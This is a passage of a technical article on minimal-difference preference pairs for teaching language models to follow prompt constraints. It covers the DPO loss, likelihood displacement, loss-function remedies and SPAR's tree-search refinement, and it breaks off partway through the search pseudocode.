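# Minimal-difference preference pairs for teaching language models to follow constraints

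## Preference pairs and constraints stated in prompts

The prompt "Write a story and end it with *The devil is in the details*" gives a language model a task, writing a story, and a constraint, ending it with that sentence. A *constraint* here is any requirement stated in the prompt that a response can satisfy or violate, such as a closing sentence, a keyword, a word limit, a table format, or a language. A model can write a good story and still violate the constraint, in which case a user who needed that exact closing sentence cannot use the story.

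Developers correct such failures partly through preference training, which uses *preference pairs*. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, and training shifts the model toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. In a *minimal-difference pair*, the chosen response satisfies a stated constraint, the rejected response violates it, and the two otherwise differ as little as possible.

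The usual way to get two responses is to run the model twice. *SPAR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the story prompt to show how this can go wrong, since one run may produce *Little Red Riding Hood* and the other *Hansel and Gretel*. The table compares such an *independently sampled pair*, whose responses the model generated separately, with a minimal-difference pair. The rejected endings are made up for illustration.

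| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Independently sampled pair | *Little Red Riding Hood*, ending "The devil is in the details." | *Hansel and Gretel*, ending "They lived happily ever after." |
| Minimal-difference pair | *Little Red Riding Hood*, ending "The devil is in the details." | The same *Little Red Riding Hood*, word for word, ending "They lived happily ever after." |

The responses in the independently sampled pair differ not only in the required sentence but also in characters, plot, length and nearly every word. Cheng and colleagues called differences between the chosen and rejected responses that are unrelated to the constraint *interfering factors*. The responses in the minimal-difference pair differ only in their endings, so only the ending can account for the label.

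Differences unrelated to success should probably average out over enough pairs. Over thousands of prompts, *Little Red Riding Hood* should land on the chosen side about as often as on the rejected side, leaving the ending as the consistent difference for the model to learn. But training can also reinforce differences that tend to accompany success. If longer stories drift away from their instructions more often, for example, training will favour shorter stories along with correct endings.

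### The DPO loss

Most of the experiments on such pairs use Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. Earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model to people's preferences and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high rewards. DPO skips the separate model and trains directly on the pairs, by minimising this loss:

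$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)
$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The subscripts $w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser, and $i$ stands for either. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, whose weights are $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A response is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

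Each $\Delta$ therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered the log-probability of one response. The *reward margin*, $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$, is the chosen response's $\Delta$ minus the rejected response's. The positive number $\beta$ scales the margin and controls how far the model may move from the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the scaled margin into a number between 0 and 1.

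Before the first update, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69 for every pair. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen story by 2 and lowers that of the rejected story by 1, the margin becomes 3. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\sigma(0.5 \times 3)$ is about 0.82, and the loss falls to about 0.20.

The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward of a response can be written as $\beta$ times its $\Delta$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term would take a lot of computation, but it cancels because both responses in a pair share a prompt. The loss therefore compares responses only within a prompt and never compares the same response under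 two different prompts.

The formula also has no term for a constraint. The constraint is a few of the words in $x$, and only the label indicates whether a response satisfied it. How developers choose the two responses therefore heavily affects what the model can learn from the loss.

### How developers make quality-based pairs

The standard method uses *quality-based pairs*, which are preference pairs whose chosen response has the higher overall quality score. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, October 2026), a report on two openly released Japanese language models, documents a recent version.

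Liu and colleagues drew most of their prompts at random from the data for the previous training stage, in which the model had learned to imitate example answers. The model generated four responses to each prompt. A separate judging model, gpt-oss-120b, gave each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. They kept a pair only if the top score was above 6, the gap was at least 2 points, and neither final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. For safety prompts, they used a judge with its own scale and thresholds. The final sets, including safety pairs, contained 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

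The length rule limits one interfering factor, but plot, wording and structure can still vary. More importantly, the judge's criteria do not mention constraints stated in the prompt. The judge may well count a missing closing sentence against usefulness or accuracy, but its instructions do not require that. The same general criteria applied to the 7,500 pairs in the smaller model's data whose prompts were collected specifically for instruction following.

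When this recipe is applied to the story prompt, one of the four stories might lack the required sentence. If the stories are otherwise equally good and the judge deducts one point for the omission, the gap is 1 and the filter discards the pair. If the story without the sentence is also the liveliest, it may get the top score, and training then pushes the model toward the violation. The pair is most likely to survive with the right label when the failing story is also worse in other ways.

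Mentioning constraints in the judge's instructions helps only partly. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) includes a judge prompt that mentions them, but the judge must give one score from 1 to 10 that combines conformity to the constraints with helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. The prompt's numbered list of criteria describes those five qualities but not conformity. A single combined score can easily hide one missed constraint among several.

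In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how well judges notice such failures. They gathered 6,011 responses to 842 instructions, and human annotators or scripts marked every constraint as followed or not. One response counted as better than another only if it did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Annotators also removed pairs that differed greatly in style or writing quality. Judges then ranked the responses, and Wen and colleagues computed the Kendall correlation between the judges' rankings and the correct order, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

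The best dedicated reward model, a network trained to score responses, reached 0.133. General-purpose models did better, especially when they checked each constraint separately. GLM-4.6 scored 0.270 when it compared whole responses and 0.422 when it checked each constraint, while Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.513 and 0.572. People who checked each constraint reached 0.755. The filtering makes this a hard test for a general quality score because, as in a minimal-difference pair, many of the other differences that such a score could reflect are gone.

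### Three tests of constraint following

Three benchmarks recur in the experiments on preference pairs. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as a required closing phrase. Its scores are the share of individual constraints satisfied and the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied, each calculated under a strict and a loose rule. The loose rule also accepts a response that passes once the program removes bold or italic marks, the first line or the last line. For example, a story that has the required final sentence but is followed by the line "Hope you enjoyed it!" fails the strict rule and passes the loose one.

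*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 820 instructions and covers constraints that code cannot always check, such as style or situation. It adds constraints to an instruction one at a time, up to five, and uses rules or a judging model to check whether a response meets each one. Its hard satisfaction rate is the share of responses that meet all their constraints, and its soft rate is the share of constraints met.

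Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench because they found that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. It has 300 prompts and 58 new code-checkable constraints, with strict and loose scoring as in IFEval. When it appeared in mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. (An unrelated test of judging models has the same name.)

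Jiang and colleagues also used their benchmark to compare two ways of judging. Three experts decided whether each of 100 responses met all its constraints. A GPT-4 judge that checked each constraint separately agreed with the experts' majority 88% of the time. Agreement fell to 67% when GPT-4 was given a standard prompt for a 0-to-10 quality score and any score above 5 counted as success. GPT-4 is an old judge and the cut-off at 5 is arbitrary, but newer results from Wen and colleagues are consistent with this finding.

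*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests how the way preference pairs are scored and selected affects DPO training. The researchers sampled two responses per prompt and varied how they scored and selected the pairs. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 77.3 on IFEval. Four runs on pairs scored by general reward models or by an AI judge without a checklist ended between 74.6 and 76.0. A run on pairs scored against a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, written for each prompt, ended at 78.6.

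These differences are small, and the paper reports moderate variation between runs on IFEval. Three of the four runs without a checklist also improved on InFoBench, another test of constraint following, so quality-based pairs may teach something about constraints, even though they didn't help with the exact kind that code can check.

An example from the same paper suggests why. For the prompt "make a sentence with 'dense'", one reward model scored one sentence 33.1 and another 8.0, although both were coherent and contained the word. A preference pair selected for that gap would contain no information about the constraint.

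However, a better label does not remove the interfering factors. For their own DPO experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues drew responses from five models and used code to pair a chosen response that satisfied every constraint with a rejected response that violated at least one. The code checks which response followed the instructions, but the two can still differ in content, wording and the model that wrote them.

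### Does the model consult the constraint?

Minimal-difference pairs are meant to fix both problems, since the preferred response satisfies the constraint, the other doesn't, and they differ in little else. If a developer trains a model on thousands of these pairs and its IFEval score rises, the model may have learned to find the constraint in the prompt and follow it, or it may have learned something simpler, such as avoiding stock endings like "happily ever after" whatever the prompt says. Either one lowers the DPO loss, because the loss only compares two responses to the same prompt.

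*Constraint attention* is how much a model's output or preference depends on the stated constraint. (It does not refer to the attention weights inside the network.) Changing the constraint tests for it. If the required sentence is replaced with *All's well that ends well*, the ending should change to match. If the prompt requires no particular ending and the model still ends with the sentence about the devil and the details, it has learned that ending as a habit.

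Benchmark scores only partly show whether a model uses the constraint stated in its prompt. A model does have to use the prompt to pass a set of items that require various closing phrases, because no single phrase would satisfy them all. But a model that never used commas would pass every IFEval item that bans them, and IFEval does not check whether the model also leaves out commas when the prompt allows them.

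The same gap affects the strongest claim in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Checklist training raised the hard satisfaction rate on FollowBench's content constraints from 60.0% to 66.4%, and the paper suggests that this kind of feedback leads models to attend to the full instruction. That may be true, but the figure measures how often responses met their constraints. The paper doesn't test whether changing a constraint changes the response to match.

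We don't yet know whether preference pairs that vary only the response teach the model to base its response on the constraint, or only to avoid whatever the rejected responses had in common. Some training methods also vary the prompt, and these bear on the question more directly.

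## What preference training learns from two nearly identical responses

Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the reward margin is too. Let $\delta_t(y)$ be how far training has raised the log-probability of the token at position $t$ of response $y$:

$$
\delta_t(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \Delta_w - \Delta_l = \sum_t \delta_t(y_w) - \sum_t \delta_t(y_l)
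$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The probability of a token depends on the prompt and the response so far.

In the minimal-difference pair for the story prompt, both responses contain the same *Little Red Riding Hood* up to the last sentence. At every position in that story, both have the same token after the same context, so the two values of $\delta_t$ are the same number and the subtraction removes them. If the shared story is $k$ tokens long, only the endings remain:

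$$
\Delta_w - \Delta_l = \sum_{t>k} \delta_t(y_w) - \sum_{t>k} \delta_t(y_l)
$$

The cancellation is exact throughout training. The shared story adds nothing to the loss or to its gradient, which sets the direction of each update to the model's weights.

The drawback is that DPO uses the comparison with the reference model to keep the model from drifting too far, but that comparison also cancels for the shared story. If updates aimed at the endings happened to make the whole story ten times less likely, the loss would not change.

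Identical tokens after the first difference do not cancel. Suppose the prompt requires the word "lantern", and the pair contrasts "She carried a lantern through the forest" with "She carried a basket through the forest". The words "through the forest" follow "lantern" in one response and "basket" in the other, so the model gives them different probabilities, and training can shift those probabilities by different amounts.

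Some researchers leave these terms out of the loss. Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Distillation*, had a stronger model correct a smaller model's wrong answers with as few edits as possible. They argue that a comparison of the full answers would spend most of each update on text that was already correct, so their version of DPO drops the shared tokens altogether. If the wrong answer is ABCD and the correction is AXCZ, the loss compares only X and Z with B and D. (MuSC, a method for training on prompts with several constraints, weights tokens differently instead.)

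*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about training models to extract information as JSON, a structured text format, from pairs that often differ in a single label. It argues that DPO spreads its updates over brackets and field names when only the label matters, which it calls gradient dilution. By the derivation above, this problem and the earlier one can only come from shared text after the first difference.

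### Constraints at the start and at the end

The position of a constraint in the response therefore affects how much of a pair cancels. Most of the pair cancels when the constraint requires a closing sentence, because everything before that sentence is the same. If the constraint requires an opening sentence, the two responses differ from the first few tokens, so the whole story stays in the margin even if it is identical word for word. A story has hundreds of tokens, so their contributions can add up even if each is very small.

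For a language constraint, almost nothing in the sum cancels, even when the two responses differ little in content. A French story and its English translation can match in plot and length, but they share few tokens.

In a pair that teaches a word limit, the chosen response might stop after 100 words while the rejected one repeats those words and continues for another 40. The 100 shared words cancel out, so the chosen response contributes only its end-of-response token, while the rejected response contributes the 40 extra words and its own end-of-response token.

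Ordinary preference training seems to change the beginnings of responses most. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model at each position in a response, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence was high for early tokens and fell sharply after that. This pattern suits a constraint on the response's language or opening sentence, which the first few tokens largely settle. Ordinary training changes the model least near the end of a response, where a constraint on the closing sentence applies, but a pair that differs only at the end confines DPO's training signal to that part.

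### The story example in numbers

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training on the minimal-difference pair raises the log-probability of the right ending by 2 nats (natural-log units) and lowers that of the wrong ending by 3. The right ending becomes about 7 times as likely as before, and the wrong one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 5, the scaled margin is 0.5, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474.

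Suppose each story in the independently sampled pair is 150 tokens long. Training raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen story by 0.02 nats and lowers it by the same amount in the rejected story, perhaps by favouring one style of narration, but makes no further change to the endings. Each shift changes a token's probability by only about 2%, but the shifts add up to 3 nats per story. The margin is therefore 6, the scaled margin is 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.437. This is lower than the loss on the minimal-difference pair, even though the model has learned nothing about the ending.

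The shift in style also reduces how much the model later learns from the ending. DPO multiplies every update from a pair by $1 - \sigma(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l))$, which is 0.5 before training and 0.35 once the scaled margin reaches 0.6. If the shift grew to 0.1 nats per token, the scaled margin would be 3 and the factor would be about 0.05, a tenth of its starting value.

Over a whole dataset, such shifts mostly average out unless the model memorises individual pairs. Some differences, though, consistently appear in the preferred response or consistently in the rejected one.

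### Constraint drift

In HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with helpfulness ratings, the preferred response is the longer one in 57% of pairs. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, studied how such pairs affect a model when someone also wants short answers. They call a pair a conflict pair if the preferred response does worse on a separate criterion, such as length or correctness, and a matching pair otherwise. They call the resulting change in the model's performance on that criterion constraint drift, even when the criterion doesn't appear in the prompt.

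For small updates, they showed, conflict pairs push the model the wrong way on the criterion and matching pairs push it back. The balance depends on how often conflicts occur and on how large they are, so Liu and Yan proposed a ratio that a developer can compute before training:

$$
\rho^*_{\text{eq}} = \frac{(1-p_c)\; \overline{|\Delta c|}_{\text{match}}}{p_c\; \overline{\Delta c}_{\text{conf}}}
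$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of conflict pairs, and the barred terms are the average gaps on the criterion in matching pairs and in conflict pairs. If lower is better, a ratio below 1 predicts that plain DPO will raise the criterion's value. HelpSteer2 has a ratio of 0.71 for length.

To test this, Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different weights on the conflict pairs. The expected response length, which was 1,227 characters before training, increased steadily with the weight, from 1,182 with the conflict pairs removed to 1,247 with them at full weight. But removing them also lost much of what the model could learn from the preferences. The average probability of favouring the chosen response rose from 0.454 to only 0.489 without conflict pairs, compared with 0.566 with them.

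The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Liu and Yan reported that plain DPO added 20 characters on HelpSteer2 in this experiment and 59 in a later comparison of methods. They calculated expected length from the probabilities that the model gave to the two responses in each pair, rather than measuring the length of new responses. Their own method, which gives less weight to severe conflict pairs and adjusts the margin during training, reduced the increase from 59 characters to 18.7 in the later comparison.

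The drift was larger on a set of pairs built for the study from grade-school maths problems. The more detailed explanation was labelled as preferred, and it was incorrect in 71% of pairs. Plain DPO raised the expected rate of wrong answers from 36% to 42%.

These results matter especially for word limits. If prompts in a dataset ask for at most 100 words and the judge tends to favour longer responses, more than half the pairs could train the model against the limit. A minimal-difference pair avoids this problem for its own constraint, because the chosen response always satisfies that constraint. The pair can still conflict with other goals, such as quality, since a story forced to end on a particular sentence may read less well than one that ends naturally.

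### Likelihood displacement

A minimal-difference pair confines the margin to the endings but does not determine whether each ending becomes more or less likely. In the example, the margin of 5 came from the right ending's log-probability rising by 2 nats and the wrong one's falling by 3. The margin would be the same if the right ending fell by 1 nat and the wrong one by 6, or if the right ending rose by 7 and the wrong one by 2. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these as three pathways, and DPO assigns all of them the same loss.

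If both endings become less likely, some other ending must become more likely. The model might now close the story with "They never saw the wolf again", which violates the constraint just as "They lived happily ever after" did. It would then have learned to avoid the rejected ending but not to write the required one.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*. They showed that it can happen even when a model is trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses, such as "Yes" and "No". The probability of the chosen token dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every such setting they tried. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts, while "Yes" became more likely.

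Displacement isn't always harmful. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most included "yes" with different capitals or spacing. They call displacement benign if the probability shifts to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

They found that safety training with DPO can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct produce two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as preferred over other responses, and trained the model on the pairs. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other.

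*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report the problem. One likely reason is that lowering a response's probability is easier than raising it. As *BPO* (2025) points out, a model can make the rejected response less likely by raising the probability of almost any other tokens, but making the chosen response more likely requires raising the probability of those exact tokens. The easier change is enough to minimize DPO's loss, which approaches zero as the rejected response's probability does, even if the chosen response becomes less likely.

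### Why similar responses can make displacement worse

An update that lowers the rejected response can also lower a chosen response that resembles it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, made this precise. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which a change of weights raises each fastest. One DPO update then changes the chosen log-probability by about

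$$
C\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big)
$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the size of the step. The first term comes from raising the chosen response. The second comes from lowering the rejected one, and it is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. The chosen response becomes less likely whenever the second term exceeds the first. Yuan and colleagues proved, in simplified settings, that the second term grows as the responses share more tokens.

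This seems to count against minimal-difference pairs, as does an earlier finding. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues observed in *Smaug* (2024) that DPO lowers the log-probability of chosen responses when the two responses in each pair differ by only a few edits. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise derives that the chosen response can become less likely when the two are similar.

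But shared tokens also make the first term larger. Each gradient in the story example is the sum of a part from the shared story, $g_s$, and a part from the ending, $g_a$ for the right ending and $g_b$ for the wrong one. Substituting these into the formula gives

$$
C\,\big(\lVert g_a \rVert^2 - \langle g_a, g_b \rangle + \langle g_s,\, g_a - g_b \rangle\big)
$$

The quantity $\lVert g_s \rVert^2$ grows with the amount of shared text, but it appears in both original terms and cancels. The outcome depends on how similar the gradients of the two endings are and on how pushing the endings apart affects the story. The length of the shared story alone therefore doesn't determine whether displacement occurs.

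To test whether the number of edits predicts displacement, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by edit distance and trained on separate groups of 512 pairs. Edit distance did not predict which groups would show displacement, and in nearly all of them the chosen responses became more likely. This shows that edit distance is a poor guide among ordinary pairs, but it is weaker evidence about pairs made by editing. The responses in UltraFeedback pairs were generated separately, so even the most similar pairs are probably much less alike than two copies of one story with different endings.

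A measure based on the model's internal representations did much better. At each position, a model computes a vector, the hidden embedding, from which it predicts the next token. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues defined the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$
\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2
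$$

On UltraFeedback, ranking pairs by this score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training lowered the probability of chosen responses most in the highest-scoring pairs and raised it in the lowest-scoring pairs. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Pairs that teach word limits may therefore be prone to displacement, since the rejected response to "at most 100 words" is nearly always the longer one.

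Their theory also explains how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. When each response is a single token, how much any other token gains depends on how well its output-layer vector aligns with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so the subtraction can remove much of it, and the remaining vector may point towards words with quite different meanings.

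One detail of the safety experiment is encouraging for constraints. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower length-adjusted scores than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. A minimal-difference pair also mixes two kinds of response, one that follows the constraint and one that violates it. It may therefore behave more like the mixed pairs, provided the model's internal representations distinguish the two endings as clearly as they distinguish refusing from complying.

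*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes displacement to interactions between pairs rather than to the pair itself. A single update on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended. With many pairs, however, updates from one spilled over to similar responses in others. The single-prompt experiments by Razin and colleagues show that displacement can occur without this spillover, but spillover could well add to it. A dataset with thousands of pairs that all reject a stock fairy-tale ending would have many similar responses for spillover to affect.

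### Remedies in the loss function

The simplest remedy adds a supervised loss, which rewards the model directly for giving the chosen response a high probability:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]
$$

The weight $\alpha$ is hard to set. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the DPO part of the push on the chosen response shrinks as the margin grows, while the supervised part stays constant. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the supervised part is 20 times as strong at the first step. Cheng and colleagues trained SPAR with $\alpha = 0.1$.

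Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, applied the supervised loss only when the chosen response had become less likely than under the reference model. They added it because their pairs were nearly identical, with about ten tokens changed in a step of a maths solution. Their training, which also included some ordinary pairs, raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on the MATH benchmark from 52.2% to 59.9%. Fodeh and colleagues added a supervised term only for tokens in the chosen response that the model had little confidence in. On a test of extracting entities and relations from scientific text, their method beat the strongest DPO variants in every comparison.

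DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, puts a penalty inside the DPO loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\beta \Delta_w)\big)\big]
$$

The penalty applies only when the chosen response is less likely under the model being trained than under the reference model, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Cho and colleagues object that the model can still lower the loss by making the rejected response even less likely. In their small test problem, DPO-Positive kept the chosen response's probability from falling but barely raised it.

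D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, gave each response a term of its own. For one pair, their two objectives are

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\Delta_w) + \sigma(\beta\Delta_l), \qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(\beta\Delta_w) - \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)
$$

APO-zero aims to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more. This makes sense when the model already writes better responses than the chosen ones, as can happen with data from older models. A developer whose model often misses a constraint would want APO-zero, since the chosen response is better than what the model tends to write.

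The choice of training objective made a large difference on CLAIR, a set of pairs in which a stronger model had lightly revised the trained model's own answers. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, APO-zero improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by up to 7.65 points and DPO improved it by up to 0.55, while APO-down made it worse at every checkpoint. APO-zero's lead over DPO was much smaller on a later version of the benchmark, where the gains were 5.95 and 5.05 points. Neither version tests whether a model follows constraints.

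Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. In the DPO loss, it replaces the model's probability for that response with a mixture:

$$
\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)
$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture never falls below half the reference model's probability, so suppressing the rejected response can add at most 0.69 nats to the margin. Any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more likely. Cho and colleagues proved that, for a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability if every step lowers the loss.

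The table applies each formula to the two ways of reaching a margin of 5, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the probability of the shared story unchanged. The supervised row leaves out the supervised loss before training, which is a constant.

| Loss | Before training | Right ending +2, wrong ending −3 | Right ending −1, wrong ending −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| DPO with supervised loss, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.693 | 0.274 | 0.574 |
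| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.693 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.124 | −0.121 |
| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.693 | 0.570 | 0.709 |

Only Bounded-DPO gives the displaced outcome a higher loss than no training. DPO-Positive gives it the same loss as no training at this setting, but that loss would drop to 0.313 if the wrong ending fell by 16 nats instead of 6. The supervised loss is clearly lower for the better outcome, but the displaced outcome's loss is still below the starting point. APO-zero gives the two outcomes nearly the same loss because $\sigma$ is almost a straight line near zero. If the changes were ten times as large, its losses would be −0.833 and −0.266, while DPO would still give both outcomes the same loss.

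On minimal-difference pairs, all four remedies have the side effect of directing part of the update to the shared story. The story cancels from a DPO update because the loss pushes the chosen response up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, and each remedy makes those pushes unequal at some stage. Reward calibration, a newer method by Chen and colleagues that rebalances the two pushes during training, has the same effect whenever it makes them unequal. This could be useful, since it lets the loss influence the probability of the story. But the model also learns again from text that has nothing to do with the constraint, and with a heavy supervised loss that text could dominate.

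Filtering the preference pairs can work better than changing the loss. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding a supervised loss stopped the refusal rate from falling, but training with plain DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised it further.

Cho and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback with DPO and with three of the remedies, then compared them on IFEval. Each score below is the average of the strict and loose results for prompts and for individual constraints.

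| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest at both model sizes, but it beat DPO by less than 2 points, and each method was run only once. The training pairs were ordinary ones, which differ in far more than a constraint. DPO also improved the smaller model, which had scored 23.03 after supervised training alone. Yet when Cho and colleagues tracked probabilities in a separate run on a small part of the same dataset, DPO made both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely. A model can therefore get better at following constraints even as the chosen responses become less likely.

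## Refining a failed response by tree search

A *refined pair* consists of a failed response and a corrected version of it. If the correction changes only what the constraint requires, the pair is also a minimal-difference pair. SPAR produces refined pairs in bulk by having a language model correct its own failed responses.

It uses two copies of one model, an actor and a refiner. The actor writes responses to prompts. The refiner judges whether each response satisfies its constraints and rewrites the ones that fail. The actor then trains on the resulting pairs, the refiner trains on its own successful judgments and rewrites, and the cycle repeats. Cheng and colleagues call this self-play, although a stronger model, GPT-4o-Mini, supplied the data used to prepare most of their models for the two roles.

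### Prompts and initial training

The pipeline needs prompts with constraints that the model sometimes violates. Cheng and colleagues filtered Infinity-Instruct, a collection of ten million conversations, by length, keywords and overlap between prompts until about 50,000 seed prompts remained.

When a model invents constraints freely, it tends to use some types far more than others. To spread them more evenly, Cheng and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of constraint types. For each seed prompt, they sampled one type as the main constraint, and a strong model rewrote the prompt to include it along with one to three others. They instructed the model to favour constraints other than length, to work them into the text instead of listing them, and to reject maths and coding problems and conflicting constraints. This left about 43,000 prompts.

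For example, the seed "Write a story about a girl in a forest" might become "Write a story of at most 100 words about a girl who carries a lantern through a forest, and end it with *The devil is in the details*."

Cheng and colleagues used 8,000 of the prompts to prepare the actor and 5,000 to prepare the refiner, and kept 30,000 for self-play. The actor learned to imitate GPT-4o-Mini's responses to its 8,000 prompts, then wrote responses for the refiner's training set. GPT-4o-Mini judged those responses and corrected the failures with as few changes as possible. The refiner trained on about 9,000 of the judgments and 3,000 of the corrections.

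Those 3,000 corrections probably do a lot to keep the two responses in each pair similar. During self-play, the refiner's prompt includes an instruction to meet all the constraints but none to leave everything else unchanged, so a small model has to learn from the corrections to make small edits. Llama-3-70B-Instruct took both roles without any initial training, so it had not seen the corrections when it began the first round.

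One reason to train two separate models was that adding judgments or corrections to the training data for the model that writes the responses seemed to make it worse at following constraints. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the large gap between the tasks and to reduced diversity in the data.

### From a failed response to a preference pair

Self-play runs for three rounds, each with 10,000 prompts. The actor writes several responses to every prompt so that failures are more likely. The refiner judges each response five times, checking the constraints one by one before it answers yes or no, and the majority answer is used. (In a separate test, voting was only slightly more accurate than a single judgment.) The pipeline keeps one judgment that agrees with the majority, because the refiner uses its explanation to decide what to fix.

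The refiner then searches for a version that passes. Breadth-first search tries versions one rewrite away from the failed response, then versions two rewrites away, and so on:

```
SEARCH(prompt, failed response, judgment)
  level = [(failed response, judgment)]
  repeat until the depth limit or node budget is reached:
    next_level = []
    for each (response, judgment) in level:
      for each of b refinements the refiner writes of that response:
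        new_judgment = majority of five judgments
        if the refinement passes: return it
        add (refinement, new_judgment) to next_level
    level = next_level
  return nothing
```

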